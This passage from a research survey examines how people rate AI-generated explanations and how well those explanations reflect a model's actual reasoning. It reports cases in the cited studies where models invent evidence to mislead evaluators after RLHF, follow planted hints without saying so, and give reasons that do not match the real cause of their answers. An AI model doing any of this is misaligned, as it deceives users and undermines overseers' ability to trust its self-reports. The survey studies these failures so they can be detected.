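This doesn't prove that the raters ignored the question. An explanation often reveals the question, as in GPT-3's "After peeing, the bladder is empty", so the classifier could partly infer what it wasn't shown. It had also learned about the world in pretraining and could probably recognize some false statements, which raters have good reason to reject. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that "shallow features like factuality and grammaticality" may affect acceptability, but factuality is hardly a shallow feature of an explanation.

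Giving the classifier the question mattered more when it had to choose among five explanations of the same answer. For 59.9% of CommonsenseQA questions, the full version chose an explanation that all three raters accepted. The explanation-only version did so for 47.3%, which is worse than taking the explanation to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability (52.0%). So the text alone helps separate good explanations from bad ones across the dataset, but it is a poor guide to which explanation best fits a particular question.

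### Length

In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) asked 216 people to rate explanations of film recommendations on qualities including how satisfying, transparent and persuasive they were. The study used 20 explanations from each of five prompts given to a language model. Ratings were higher for explanations that were longer (a correlation of 0.458 with word count) and harder to read (−0.307 with a standard score for reading ease). Language models that rated the explanations also favored long ones.

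The correlation with length doesn't show that adding words to an explanation would raise its rating. One prompt produced much shorter explanations than the others, about 28 words on average, and these also had the lowest average rating. If its 20 explanations were the shortest and the lowest-rated of the 100, and length were otherwise unrelated to rating, the correlation would be 0.48. The real data can't be that neat, but the difference between this prompt and the other four could account for much of the observed correlation of 0.458.

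The short explanations, which were also the only ones based on how the system had actually chosen the film, received an average rating of 3.12 out of 5. Participants gave the highest average, 3.63, to explanations from a prompt that contained nothing about the user's viewing history or the system's reasons. The model tended to invent a viewing history or a favorite genre for these explanations. Participants had little chance of noticing because they were judging recommendations for someone else. People reading about their own viewing habits might notice more of the invented details.

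Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence from an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They kept a model's answer the same and varied the explanation. The 179 participants in this part of the study each saw 40 questions and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

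Participants in a study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than the version without reasons, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a participant would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, where guessing would give 0.5.

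Long explanations in this experiment usually offered more reasons, so length and content still changed together. Participants also judged whether the answer was correct, which is not quite the same as judging whether the explanation justifies it. To isolate length, researchers could pad an explanation with words that add nothing and have different people rate each version. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) is a similar project on chatbot responses, with separate human studies of changes in length, structure, jargon and flattery. Its participants also had to justify their judgments in detail, which could help show what they had noticed.

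### Confident wording

Steyvers and colleagues also varied the tone by opening each explanation with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of its answer. People's estimates rose with each step up in confidence for all three language models in the study.

One question asked about a moving cart that hits a stationary one and sticks to it. The model correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. The short, confident explanation was that velocity "is conserved in collisions". This is false, because collisions conserve momentum, and the carts share a velocity because they are stuck together. A reader who doesn't remember this can judge the explanation by little besides its tone and the correct-looking answer.

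A confident tone can be useful if it matches the evidence. The models' internal probabilities predicted which answers were right much better than people's estimates did. When the researchers selected only responses whose wording matched those probabilities, people's estimates followed the models' accuracy more closely. In a plausibility study, however, raters usually see only answers that the dataset marks as correct. A cautious explanation could receive lower ratings there, although the same caution would help readers in ordinary use, where some answers are wrong.

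### Restating the question

The correlation of 0.05 between new information and acceptability suggests that raters often accept explanations that merely restate the question and answer. But this correlation is hard to interpret because ECQA's explanations had the most new information and also refuted answer options that raters couldn't see. The correlation was 0.38 on CommonsenseQA in the study by Mishra and colleagues, whose raters saw the other options.

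In one example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, the first sentence describes an officer standing beside a large structure, the second has an officer enjoying coffee in a shop, and the gold label is contradiction. All three raters accepted the explanation that standing to one side in a structure "is not the same as enjoying coffee in a shop", which is barely a reason. They didn't all accept a similar explanation that the officer is "not necessarily" enjoying coffee, perhaps because "not necessarily" suggests that the second sentence could still be true. If so, the raters checked that the explanation fitted the label but asked for little more.

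### Agreeing with the answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues had told raters to treat the gold answer as correct. Mishra and colleagues studied what happens without that instruction. In their study, 22 people at an industrial research lab each answered 15 questions, then saw a model's answer and an explanation of it, and rated the explanation from 1 (actively misleading) to 7 (helpful). The model was right 66% of the time for half of the participants and 90% of the time for the other half.

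Participants with the less accurate model rated its explanations lower, even for answers they agreed with, so the model's mistakes seem to have made its other explanations less convincing. With 11 people per group, the size of the effect is uncertain. But it suggests that benchmarks using only correct predictions will tend to overestimate how convincing users find a model whose mistakes they also see.

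An explanation can also change whether a rater agrees with the answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against possible answers to everyday questions, and found that these arguments sway how plausible people find the answers. Researchers who want to measure the effect of prior agreement should therefore ask for the rater's own answer before showing the explanation, as *e-ViL* and FEB did. If they ask afterwards, they can't tell whether a rater liked the explanation because she already agreed with the answer, or agreed because the explanation convinced her.

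### Ratings compared with usefulness

A convincing explanation may not help anyone answer a question. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, tested this by having crowd workers answer a question, read a model's explanation and answer again. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The questions came from OpenBookQA and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts to answer, such as whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance.

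The researchers called an explanation useful if people were wrong before reading it and right afterwards, and not useful if they were wrong afterwards. If people were right both times, the explanation's effect was unclear. The table gives the percentage of explanations in each category. T5-Large and T5-3B are smaller models that the researchers trained to explain their answers.

| Questions and model | Useful | Not useful | Unclear |
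|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA, GPT-3 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 53.9 |
| StrategyQA, T5-3B | 18.1 | 35.2 | 46.7 |
| StrategyQA, T5-Large | 15.1 | 44.1 | 40.8 |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3 | 16.1 | 54.2 | 29.7 |
| OpenBookQA, T5-3B | 14.9 | 50.6 | 34.5 |
| OpenBookQA, T5-Large | 14.9 | 59.8 | 25.3 |

T5-Large was the most accurate of the three models at answering the questions, but it wrote the fewest useful explanations on StrategyQA and tied for the fewest on OpenBookQA.

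These categories don't show whether the explanations helped on balance, because "not useful" includes both people who were wrong both before and after reading and people whom the explanation misled. With GPT-3's explanations, the majority was right on about 74% of StrategyQA questions after reading, but it could have been right on anywhere from 54% to 80% before. The explanations might have done anything from adding 20 points to taking away about five. A second group that answered twice without reading an explanation would have shown how often people change their answers anyway.

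Usefulness also has faults as a measure of quality. One explanation dated the start of the Harlem Renaissance to the late 1600s, about two centuries too early, but it still helped people answer the Al Capone question correctly because it placed the movement before his birth. For a question about whether the gods Apollo and Baldur have similar interests, the explanation described Apollo as the god of the sun and the arts and Baldur as the god of light and peace. This seems like a reasonable argument for the gold answer, yes, but most readers still answered incorrectly.

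Joshi and colleagues also examined properties like those in the acceptability study, including grammar, factuality and new information. No property or pair of properties was enough to predict which explanations would be useful. An explanation's association with the model's own answer was only weakly related to its usefulness, which makes sense because a good argument for a wrong answer misleads people. But plausibility raters who accept the given answer have good reason to reward that association.

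In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted how models would answer follow-up questions, first without explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. An accuracy gain that small could easily be chance.

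Explanations can mislead people when the model is wrong. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw explanations without sources answered 78.2% of questions correctly when the model was right, but 17.2% when it was wrong. Explanations made people more likely to follow both right and wrong answers, and raised their ratings of the response. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) describes a similar problem in fact-checking, where explanations help except when they are convincingly wrong. Participants who were given evidence or explanations generally had confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when their judgments were wrong.

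### When approval becomes the target

The risk grows when researchers use ratings to choose a model's explanations or to train the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues did this in a mild form. For each question, their filter picked the one of GPT-3's five explanations that raters seemed most likely to accept. Raters then compared that explanation with the dataset's.

| Rival explanations | GPT-3 preferred, before filtering | GPT-3 preferred, after filtering | Rival preferred, before filtering | Rival preferred, after filtering |
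|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 78.9 | 93.5 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| ECQA | 45.7 | 70.1 | 44.5 | 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 40.7 | 43.2 | 49.6 | 49.9 |

The filter replaced GPT-3's explanation for 62.4% of the CommonsenseQA questions. If raters' preferences stayed the same on the other questions, GPT-3's share of preferences against ECQA rose by about 39 points where the explanation changed. The gain on SNLI may have been small because the filter replaced only 36.4% of the explanations there and GPT-3 had written fewer acceptable ones to choose from.

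Raters also scored the filtered explanations on the separate attributes. On both tasks, these explanations contained more new information than the originals, supported the answer better and were more likely to contain enough information, but their grammar was worse. This is good evidence that raters' approval depends on substance, because a filter that rewarded polish would have improved the grammar first. The filter also worked about as well on votes from people who had taken no part in the earlier studies, so it hadn't just learned the preferences of a few raters. But on CommonsenseQA, the filtered explanations scored slightly lower than the originals for factuality.

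Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) optimizes for human approval much more strongly than picking the best of five explanations does. It trains a reward model to predict people's judgments, then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong outputs more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could read the story, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct.

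The table shows the change in how often people approved the output, and the percentage of wrong outputs they accepted. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval, in points | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
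| Programs, the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent, and one started out defending one option but ended up defending the other. After training, the arguments were more coherent and their errors were subtler. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented afterward was more persuasive. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator wrote that they showed the answer was correct.

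Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and dispute that this was a realistic test of RLHF. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that training cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tried this only with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

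Their criticism is convincing for the story task. The original experiment still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained model, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would have this effect. The flaw matters for plausibility studies because a reward model that can't see the story can only reward arguments that sound right, and a rater who lacks the relevant knowledge is in much the same position. When the reward model could check arguments against the story, training for approval made the answers more accurate. Wen and colleagues themselves found that a model trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when it was wrong.

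Researchers can also train for something other than plausibility ratings. Joshi and colleagues trained T5-Large to write explanations that helped a second model answer related questions, such as a reworded version of the original or one with the opposite answer. The share of useful explanations rose from 15.1% to 17.0%, and the share that left people with a wrong answer fell from 44.1% to 40.2%. The model's own accuracy dropped by two points. The gains are small, and the training score was only weakly related to usefulness for people. But the researchers checked the explanations against people's answers, which they hadn't used as a reward in training. A team that trains on plausibility ratings needs a similar outside check, because it can't tell from higher ratings whether the explanations are better or merely more convincing.

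## Plausibility ratings compared with tests of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality in any test of faithfulness, because raters never see how the model reached its answer.

### The argument against asking raters

Raters would need to know a model's reasoning to judge whether an explanation matches it. They don't, and if people did know it, they wouldn't need the explanation. A rater can only compare the explanation with the one they would have given, so the rating measures plausibility even if the question is about faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg reject gold explanations and gold answers as standards for a similar reason. Both reflect what the model ought to do, whereas a test of faithfulness should work equally well when the model is wrong.

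They also reject the idea that an explanation is faithful if people perform better with it. In their invented example, a system claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model's answer, but it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the model is right 70% of the time. People who always follow the model also score 70%, but people who find highlighted punctuation silly and switch to the other answer when they see it score 100%. They gain 30 points from highlights that have no connection with how the model works. Any link between how sensible the explanations look and how often the model is right will help people in this way.

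The weak point of the argument is the assumption that people either understand a model or don't, because someone can know a fair amount about a model and still need explanations. If explanations for film reviews repeatedly attribute negative labels to the word "boring", and a rater sees 20 more reviews containing "boring" and the model labels most of them positive, the rater has good reason to doubt those explanations. So a rater who sees many predictions can learn something about faithfulness.

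But the rater learns this from the record of predictions, not from how convincing each explanation is. Ordinary rating forms don't provide that record. A rater in FEB saw ten unrelated questions, each with a correct answer, which is hardly enough to learn the model's habits. A bad explanation also doesn't prove that the model reasoned differently, since a muddled text may accurately describe a muddled computation. The argument therefore holds for plausibility ratings as researchers usually collect them, but it doesn't rule out every experiment with people.

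### Whether readers can tell what influenced the model

Current reasoning models write out a long chain of steps before answering, which might seem to show raters the process they couldn't see before. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in such a text influenced later ones. They used texts that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written while solving 15 simple maths problems. To check whether one sentence had influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model generate the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it.

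Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the later sentence. Participants picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If they knew some answers and guessed the rest, they knew only about 5%. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, they were right only about 40% of the time. Neither education nor experience with AI made a difference. The best scorers earned a bonus, so participants had a reason to try.

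In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that restates the distance, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model instead considered what to find first. Deleting the restated distance had no such effect, presumably because the distance was also in the question. Readers probably look for the source of the information, whereas the test measures what prompted the next sentence. The result shows that people are bad at identifying what influences the text, but not that they misunderstand the arithmetic.

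Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer instead. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same answer as before. The importance of a step, which they call its advantage, is

*A* = *Q* − *V*

where *V* is the probability of that answer just before the step and *Q* is the probability just after it. In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't move. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important on the page.

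In this study the readers were language models. Capable ones beat a simple baseline at finding the important steps, but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the estimates allowed. Training a model for the task brought it close to that limit on responses with wrong final answers, but not on those with correct ones. This is a problem for plausibility benchmarks, which usually show raters only correct answers. It also suggests that the text lacks some of the information needed to find the important steps, so careless reading can't fully explain the low scores. Du and colleagues worked with fairly small models on maths problems, so the amount of missing information may differ for other models and tasks.

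### Erasing the words an explanation cites

Since reading is unreliable, most tests of faithfulness change something and observe what the model does. The simplest apply to highlights. If the highlighted words mattered, removing them should change the prediction, and keeping only those words should preserve it. Researchers express these two expectations as

comprehensiveness = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *x* without *r*)

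sufficiency = *p*(*ŷ* | *x*) − *p*(*ŷ* | *r* alone)

where *x* is the input, *ŷ* is the model's original answer, *r* is the set of highlighted words and *p* is the probability the model gives to that answer. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency close to zero.

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the example review "The movie was boring but visually ok". A model labels the review negative and cites "boring" as the reason. Suppose the model gives the negative label a probability of 0.90 for the whole sentence, 0.35 without "boring" and 0.85 for "boring" alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05, so the explanation passes both tests.

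Both measures can be misleading when several words provide the same evidence. If a review calls a film dull and boring, removing either word may not change the model's prediction, because the other is still there. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this problem to an assumption behind all such tests, that the parts of an input contribute independently.

A sentence with missing words is also unlike the model's usual input, so the output may change because the sentence is damaged rather than because information is missing. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) masked pixels in order of their supposed importance to an image classifier and recorded how fast its accuracy fell. Accuracy fell faster with a random order than with the order from Grad-CAM, an established explanation method, so by the test's standard the random order was the better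 explanation. More likely, holes scattered over the whole picture disrupt the classifier more than one solid patch does.

Erasure is hardest to apply to free-text explanations. For the question about applying for a job, one worker's explanation cited the interview, which the question doesn't mention, so there is nothing to erase.

### Changing the input and reading the new explanation

Researchers can test free-text explanations by changing the input in a way that alters the model's answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions the change. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) describes a version that inserts a random adjective or adverb. If the answer changes but the explanation leaves out the inserted word, the explanation is unfaithful.

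A model can pass this test with unfaithful explanations if they always repeat the whole question, because they will then always contain the inserted word. The test also counts an explanation as faithful when the answer doesn't change, which happened for 10% to 70% of the questions with models trained to follow instructions. Suppose the answer changes for 40% of questions, and the explanation mentions the inserted word in only half of those cases. The model still scores 80%, because the 60% of questions with unchanged answers all count as faithful.

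Reordering the answer options changes the input without adding any text. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model has to classify the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" as plausible or implausible. It picks option B, and picks B again when the two options are swapped, which reverses its answer. Its first explanation is that throw-ins are common in football and that a player like Silva could certainly take one. Its second is that goalkeepers or defenders usually take them. Someone who knows little about football might accept either explanation, and neither mentions the position of the answer. One example could be an accident, but if a model does this for many questions, the reasons it gives are clearly not the ones that determine its answers.

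### Planting a hint

The same idea works with a hint that points to a particular answer. Researchers record the model's answer without the hint and then with it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies this test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint that all point to the same wrong answer. One attributes the answer to a Stanford professor, another refers to a supposed earlier conversation in which the model chose it, and a third puts it in a fake answer key in the question's metadata.

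Du and colleagues report that studies by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025 found that models frequently follow such hints without mentioning them. Plausibility raters would probably reward the omission, because an invented chemical argument could be quite convincing, while "a professor thinks so" is a poor justification for an answer about chemistry. Raters would never see such a case in benchmarks that include only correct predictions, since the hinted answer is always wrong.

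Answers can also change by chance, which distorts the measured disclosure rate. Suppose 120 answers switch to the hinted option, but 20 of them would have switched in any second run. If 60 explanations mention the hint, all of them for the other 100 answers, the measured rate is 50%, while the rate among answers that the hint changed is 60%. The wording of the hints also affects the rate. *Lie to Me* uses more explicit hints than the study by Chen and colleagues did, and acknowledges that this may raise both the share of answers that change and the share of explanations that mention the hint. A disclosure rate therefore applies only to the set of hints tested and does not measure a model's general honesty about its reasons, since most ordinary questions contain no hint.

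Researchers have also put the hint into the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the reasoning contains an inserted instruction to leave Einstein out of the answer. In the mild version, the stated reason is that pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. The extreme version includes a statement of hatred for humans. As the title indicates, the inserted text influences the output, but the models do not acknowledge this. The test is artificial because the model didn't write the inserted text, but it separates whether the reasoning affects the answer from whether the model's later account of the answer is true, which are easy to confuse.

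### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

If a model uses its written reasoning, damaging that reasoning should affect the answer. Agarwal and colleagues describe two such tests by Lanham and colleagues (2023). One cuts the reasoning off partway and has the model answer immediately, and the other adds mistakes to the reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it without using the written reasoning.

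A model can settle on an answer early and still explain it accurately, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the explanation is false. Current models often settle early. When Du and colleagues switched on the reasoning mode of a small Qwen3 model, the correct answer was more likely than not at every step in 61% of responses, up from 24%. On these problems the model hardly depended on the text, even if all the mathematics in it was sound.

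A changed answer is also hard to interpret. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning mostly follows the explicit answer in it, such as a closing line that gives the result. If so, corrupting that line would change the output, but corrupting the calculation above it would not. A researcher might conclude that the calculation played no part in reaching the answer, although the model could have relied on it when first writing the chain.

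### Predicting the model's behaviour

Simulatability tests leave the model's explanation unchanged and measure whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. In the simplest version, the person predicts the model's answer on the same input that the explanation is for. The invented highlights would pass this version easily. If there are two possible answers, a person who knows the correct one would be right every time by predicting it when content words are highlighted and the other answer when commas are highlighted.

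It is harder to predict the model's answers to new inputs. Suppose a model's explanation is that it labels a review negative because it contains the word "boring". A reader would then expect a negative label for another review with that word. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) defines two measures for this kind of test:

precision = the share of new inputs for which the model's output is among those the reader expected

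generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of new inputs to which the explanation applies

The explanation about "boring" has low precision if the model labels many reviews containing that word as positive. An explanation that applies only to near-copies of the original review has low generality, even if it is precise.

The best recent evidence for model-written explanations comes from a test of faithfulness. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other language models predicted how a model would answer, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. Results were similar when the predictors read the chain of reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users. Larger models did better within the Qwen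 3 family, but there was no clear trend among proprietary models, and more reasoning brought little improvement.

Purely invented explanations probably would not help this much, so the explanations must contain real information about what the models do. But even in the best cases, they left about two thirds of the mistakes uncorrected. An explanation can also predict behaviour without describing its cause, if the stated reason and the real one usually occur together. The predictors here were language models, which may benefit more from another model's explanations than people do. In the study with 28 participants described earlier, explanations barely improved people's predictions.

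### Activation patching

All of these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. Yeo and colleagues examined the model's internal state with activation patching, which copies parts of that state from one run to another.

One of their questions asks what kind of parents make the happiest child. The researchers first run the model on it normally and save the internal states. They then replace "parents" with "action", so that a different answer becomes appropriate, and run the model again. Finally, they repeat this second run many times, each time restoring the saved state for one word at one layer of the network. The effect of that state is

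*p*(original output, after restoring the state) − *p*(original output, in the altered run)

A large effect means this state carried information the model needed. Doing this for every word and layer gives a map of what mattered to the answer, and the same procedure gives a second map for the explanation. The faithfulness score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The idea is that an explanation is more likely to be faithful if the model used the same information to write it as to choose the answer.

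However, the score doesn't check what the explanation states. One question asks whether a sentence about two girls decorating a tree in a room with blue curtains implies that the curtains are red. A model correctly answered no, but explained that the sentence gives no information about the colour of the curtains. That explanation is false, yet it scored 0.74. The score doesn't show whether the model overlooked the colour, which would make its explanation faithful, or used the colour and then misreported its reasoning.

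The method also requires access to the model's internal states, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models. It takes one run for every combination of word and layer, and the replacement text must have the same number of tokens as the original.

Yeo and colleagues compared their score with two others, using six versions of Gemma 2 on the questions in CoS-E. One was the test that inserts an adjective or adverb. The other, CC-SHAP, also compares what mattered to the answer with what mattered to the explanation, but estimates each word's importance from many partial versions of the input. The table shows each score multiplied by 100. "Chat" marks versions trained to follow instructions.

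| Model | Accuracy | Inserted word | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42 | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| 2B chat | 58 | 57 | 74 | 25 |
| 9B | 58 | 20 | 35 | 18 |
| 9B chat | 76 | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| 27B | 68 | 20 | 40 | 34 |
| 27B chat | 76 | 59 | 15 | 37 |

The 9B and 27B chat models score almost the same on two of the tests, but on CC-SHAP one is the best of the six models and the other is the worst. At least one of these tests must be measuring something other than faithfulness. Yeo and colleagues think the problem is CC-SHAP. When they checked it on the ComVE statements, its method of estimating importance ranked the words they had replaced above the rest in only 12% of the altered statements, compared with nearly 95% for activation patching. This comparison is unfair to CC-SHAP, because restoring the state at a replaced word largely undoes the replacement, so patching is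 almost certain to rank those words highly.

Sun (2026) argues in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single metric is sufficient across all tasks and applications. A study that reports one faithfulness score should therefore name the test at least as prominently as the score.

### Studies that measured both properties

The table splits raters' judgments of GPT-3's explanations of gold answers by whether GPT-3 had chosen the gold answer when answering by itself. The percentages of yes votes are approximate, converted from the averages that Wiegreffe and colleagues report.

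| Raters' judgment | CommonsenseQA, same answer | CommonsenseQA, different answer | SNLI, same answer | SNLI, different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 75 | 75 | 45 | 55 |
| Supports the answer | 85 | 65 | 40 | 55 |
| Gives new information | 50 | 65 | 45 | 60 |

If GPT-3 would have rejected an answer, an explanation of that answer can't describe how GPT-3 arrived at it. On CommonsenseQA, raters accepted such explanations as often as explanations of answers GPT-3 agreed with, and on SNLI they accepted them slightly more often. With about 125 questions in each CommonsenseQA group, the comparison could have missed a true difference of up to about eight percentage points, but not a strong link between acceptability and faithfulness. Raters on CommonsenseQA more often judged that an explanation supported the answer when GPT-3 agreed with that answer. On SNLI the difference ran the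 other way, so judgments of support aren't a dependable sign of faithfulness either.

Wiegreffe and colleagues concluded that the explanations were not faithful enough for real use. They also suggested a more benign reason for the result, that GPT-3 may know enough about several options to make a reasonable case for each. The finding shows that raters can't detect whether a model would choose the answer it is defending, but nobody tested how faithful GPT-3's explanations were when it did agree with the answer.

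Brandl and Eberle (2024) studied highlights in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. Four language models classified film reviews as positive or negative and searched news articles for signs of forced labour. When a model answered correctly, the researchers asked it which words had supported its answer. They measured plausibility as the agreement between those words and the words people had marked, using Cohen's kappa, which compares two sets of judgments. They measured faithfulness by masking the model's chosen words and recording how far its probability for the correct answer fell.

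On the English reviews, agreement was between 0.53 and 0.60 for three of the models and between 0.32 and 0.35 for the fourth. It was lower for the news articles, from 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability and from 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, which has more recognizable keywords. The researchers also used layer-wise relevance propagation to calculate highlights from the models' internal signals. These highlights barely agreed with people's, but all three kinds of highlight did about equally well in the masking test.

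The human highlights were about as faithful as the models' own, even though the people who made them had never seen these models. This makes sense for a film review, where a word like "boring" matters to anyone who judges the review correctly. The masking test may therefore have measured which words matter to the task more than which words a particular model used. Rating only correct answers makes the two more likely to overlap, because a model that answers correctly has more often relied on the words a person would rely on. The calculated highlights were also at a disadvantage, because their most relevant words were often in the instructions rather than in the text to be classified.

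Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of explanations for e-SNLI and ComVE, then compared the ratings with their activation-patching scores for faithfulness. They found that models with more plausible explanations also had more faithful ones, particularly on ComVE, but they urge caution because the sample was small. With six models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

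A more basic problem is that general ability could produce the link between plausibility and faithfulness even if the two were otherwise unrelated, because larger models and chat models tend to do better at everything. On ComVE, the correlation between the six models' accuracy and their faithfulness scores, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.85. It falls to about 0.62 without the smallest model, whose faithfulness score was below zero.

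Another problem is that one of the six items on GPT-4o's questionnaire was whether the explanation accurately reflects how the model made its decision. GPT-4o received the question, the answer, the explanation and some gold explanations, but no information about the model's computation. Like a human rater, it could answer this item only by judging how convincing the explanation was.

Two other studies found little or no connection. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compared four explanations of the same input and found only a weak correlation between how plausible an explanation was and how precisely it let people predict the model. It reports that noise in the annotations can't account for this. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), researchers trained models so that the same parts of the input would matter to an answer and to its explanation. Three annotators gave the explanations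 an average plausibility of 2.92 out of 3 before this training and 2.88 after it. So training for this kind of faithfulness needn't make explanations less convincing, but with only 80 explanations and scores this close to the maximum, the study could hardly have detected an improvement.

### Why the results differ

The positive correlation comes from comparing models with one another, and the weak one comes from comparing explanations of the same input, so both can be true. Suppose a small model's explanations average 40 for plausibility and 10 for faithfulness, and a large model's average 80 and 40. The large model scores higher on both, but within either model, the most convincing explanations may be no more faithful than the least convincing. In that case, plausibility scores might help someone a little in choosing between the models, but not in deciding whether to believe a particular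 explanation.

The choice of questions also affects how closely plausibility matches faithfulness. Wang and Wang point out that a faithful explanation will look only as plausible as the way the model itself works. On easy questions that a model answers correctly, its reasons are more likely to coincide with people's, so plausible explanations also appear to be faithful. When the model relies on a planted hint, the order of the options or a quirk of its training data, a faithful explanation will look implausible.

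Wang and Wang showed that faithful explanations can score very poorly on a plausibility measure. They built a simple handwritten-digit classifier whose workings they knew exactly, and scored its explanations by checking whether the most important pixel lay inside a box around the digit. The explanations scored 100%. They then changed one weight for each digit so that the top left pixel, far from any digit, contributed most to every prediction. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 79.51% and its explanations were still exactly right, but their score fell to zero.

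The example slightly exaggerates the measure's flaw. The top left pixel added the same amount to every digit's score, so it never affected which digit the classifier chose. However large its contribution, that pixel wouldn't help someone understand why the classifier chose a 7 and not a 1. But the explanation still described the classifier correctly, and it got the lowest possible score for doing so.

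Some of the gap may also come from how researchers collect plausibility scores. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), which calls self-explanations "Highly Plausible, Questionably Faithful", attributes their high plausibility partly to how studies evaluate it. For instance, an unusual explanation that is both reasonable and faithful can score lower when it is compared with a human explanation, especially on ambiguous or subjective questions.

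### Whether plausibility is worth pursuing

Agarwal and colleagues consider plausibility dangerous when people mistake it for faithfulness. They imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and whose explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level. The physician finds this reassuring and accepts the prediction, but the model actually relied on the number of days since the patient's last visit and the day of the week of the appointment. A panel of doctors might well rate the explanation highly, and the higher their ratings, the less likely anyone would be to discover the fault. If ill patients come in more often and have unusual blood counts, the explanation might even do fairly well on a simulatability test.

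They suspect that current training makes this worse, because human feedback rewards text that people find coherent. The worry is reasonable, but the studies above don't establish that making explanations more plausible has to make them less faithful. Yeo and colleagues found that chat models scored higher on both, and in the small study with three annotators, training for faithfulness left plausibility almost unchanged. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that making explanations more plausible doesn't guarantee that they become more faithful.

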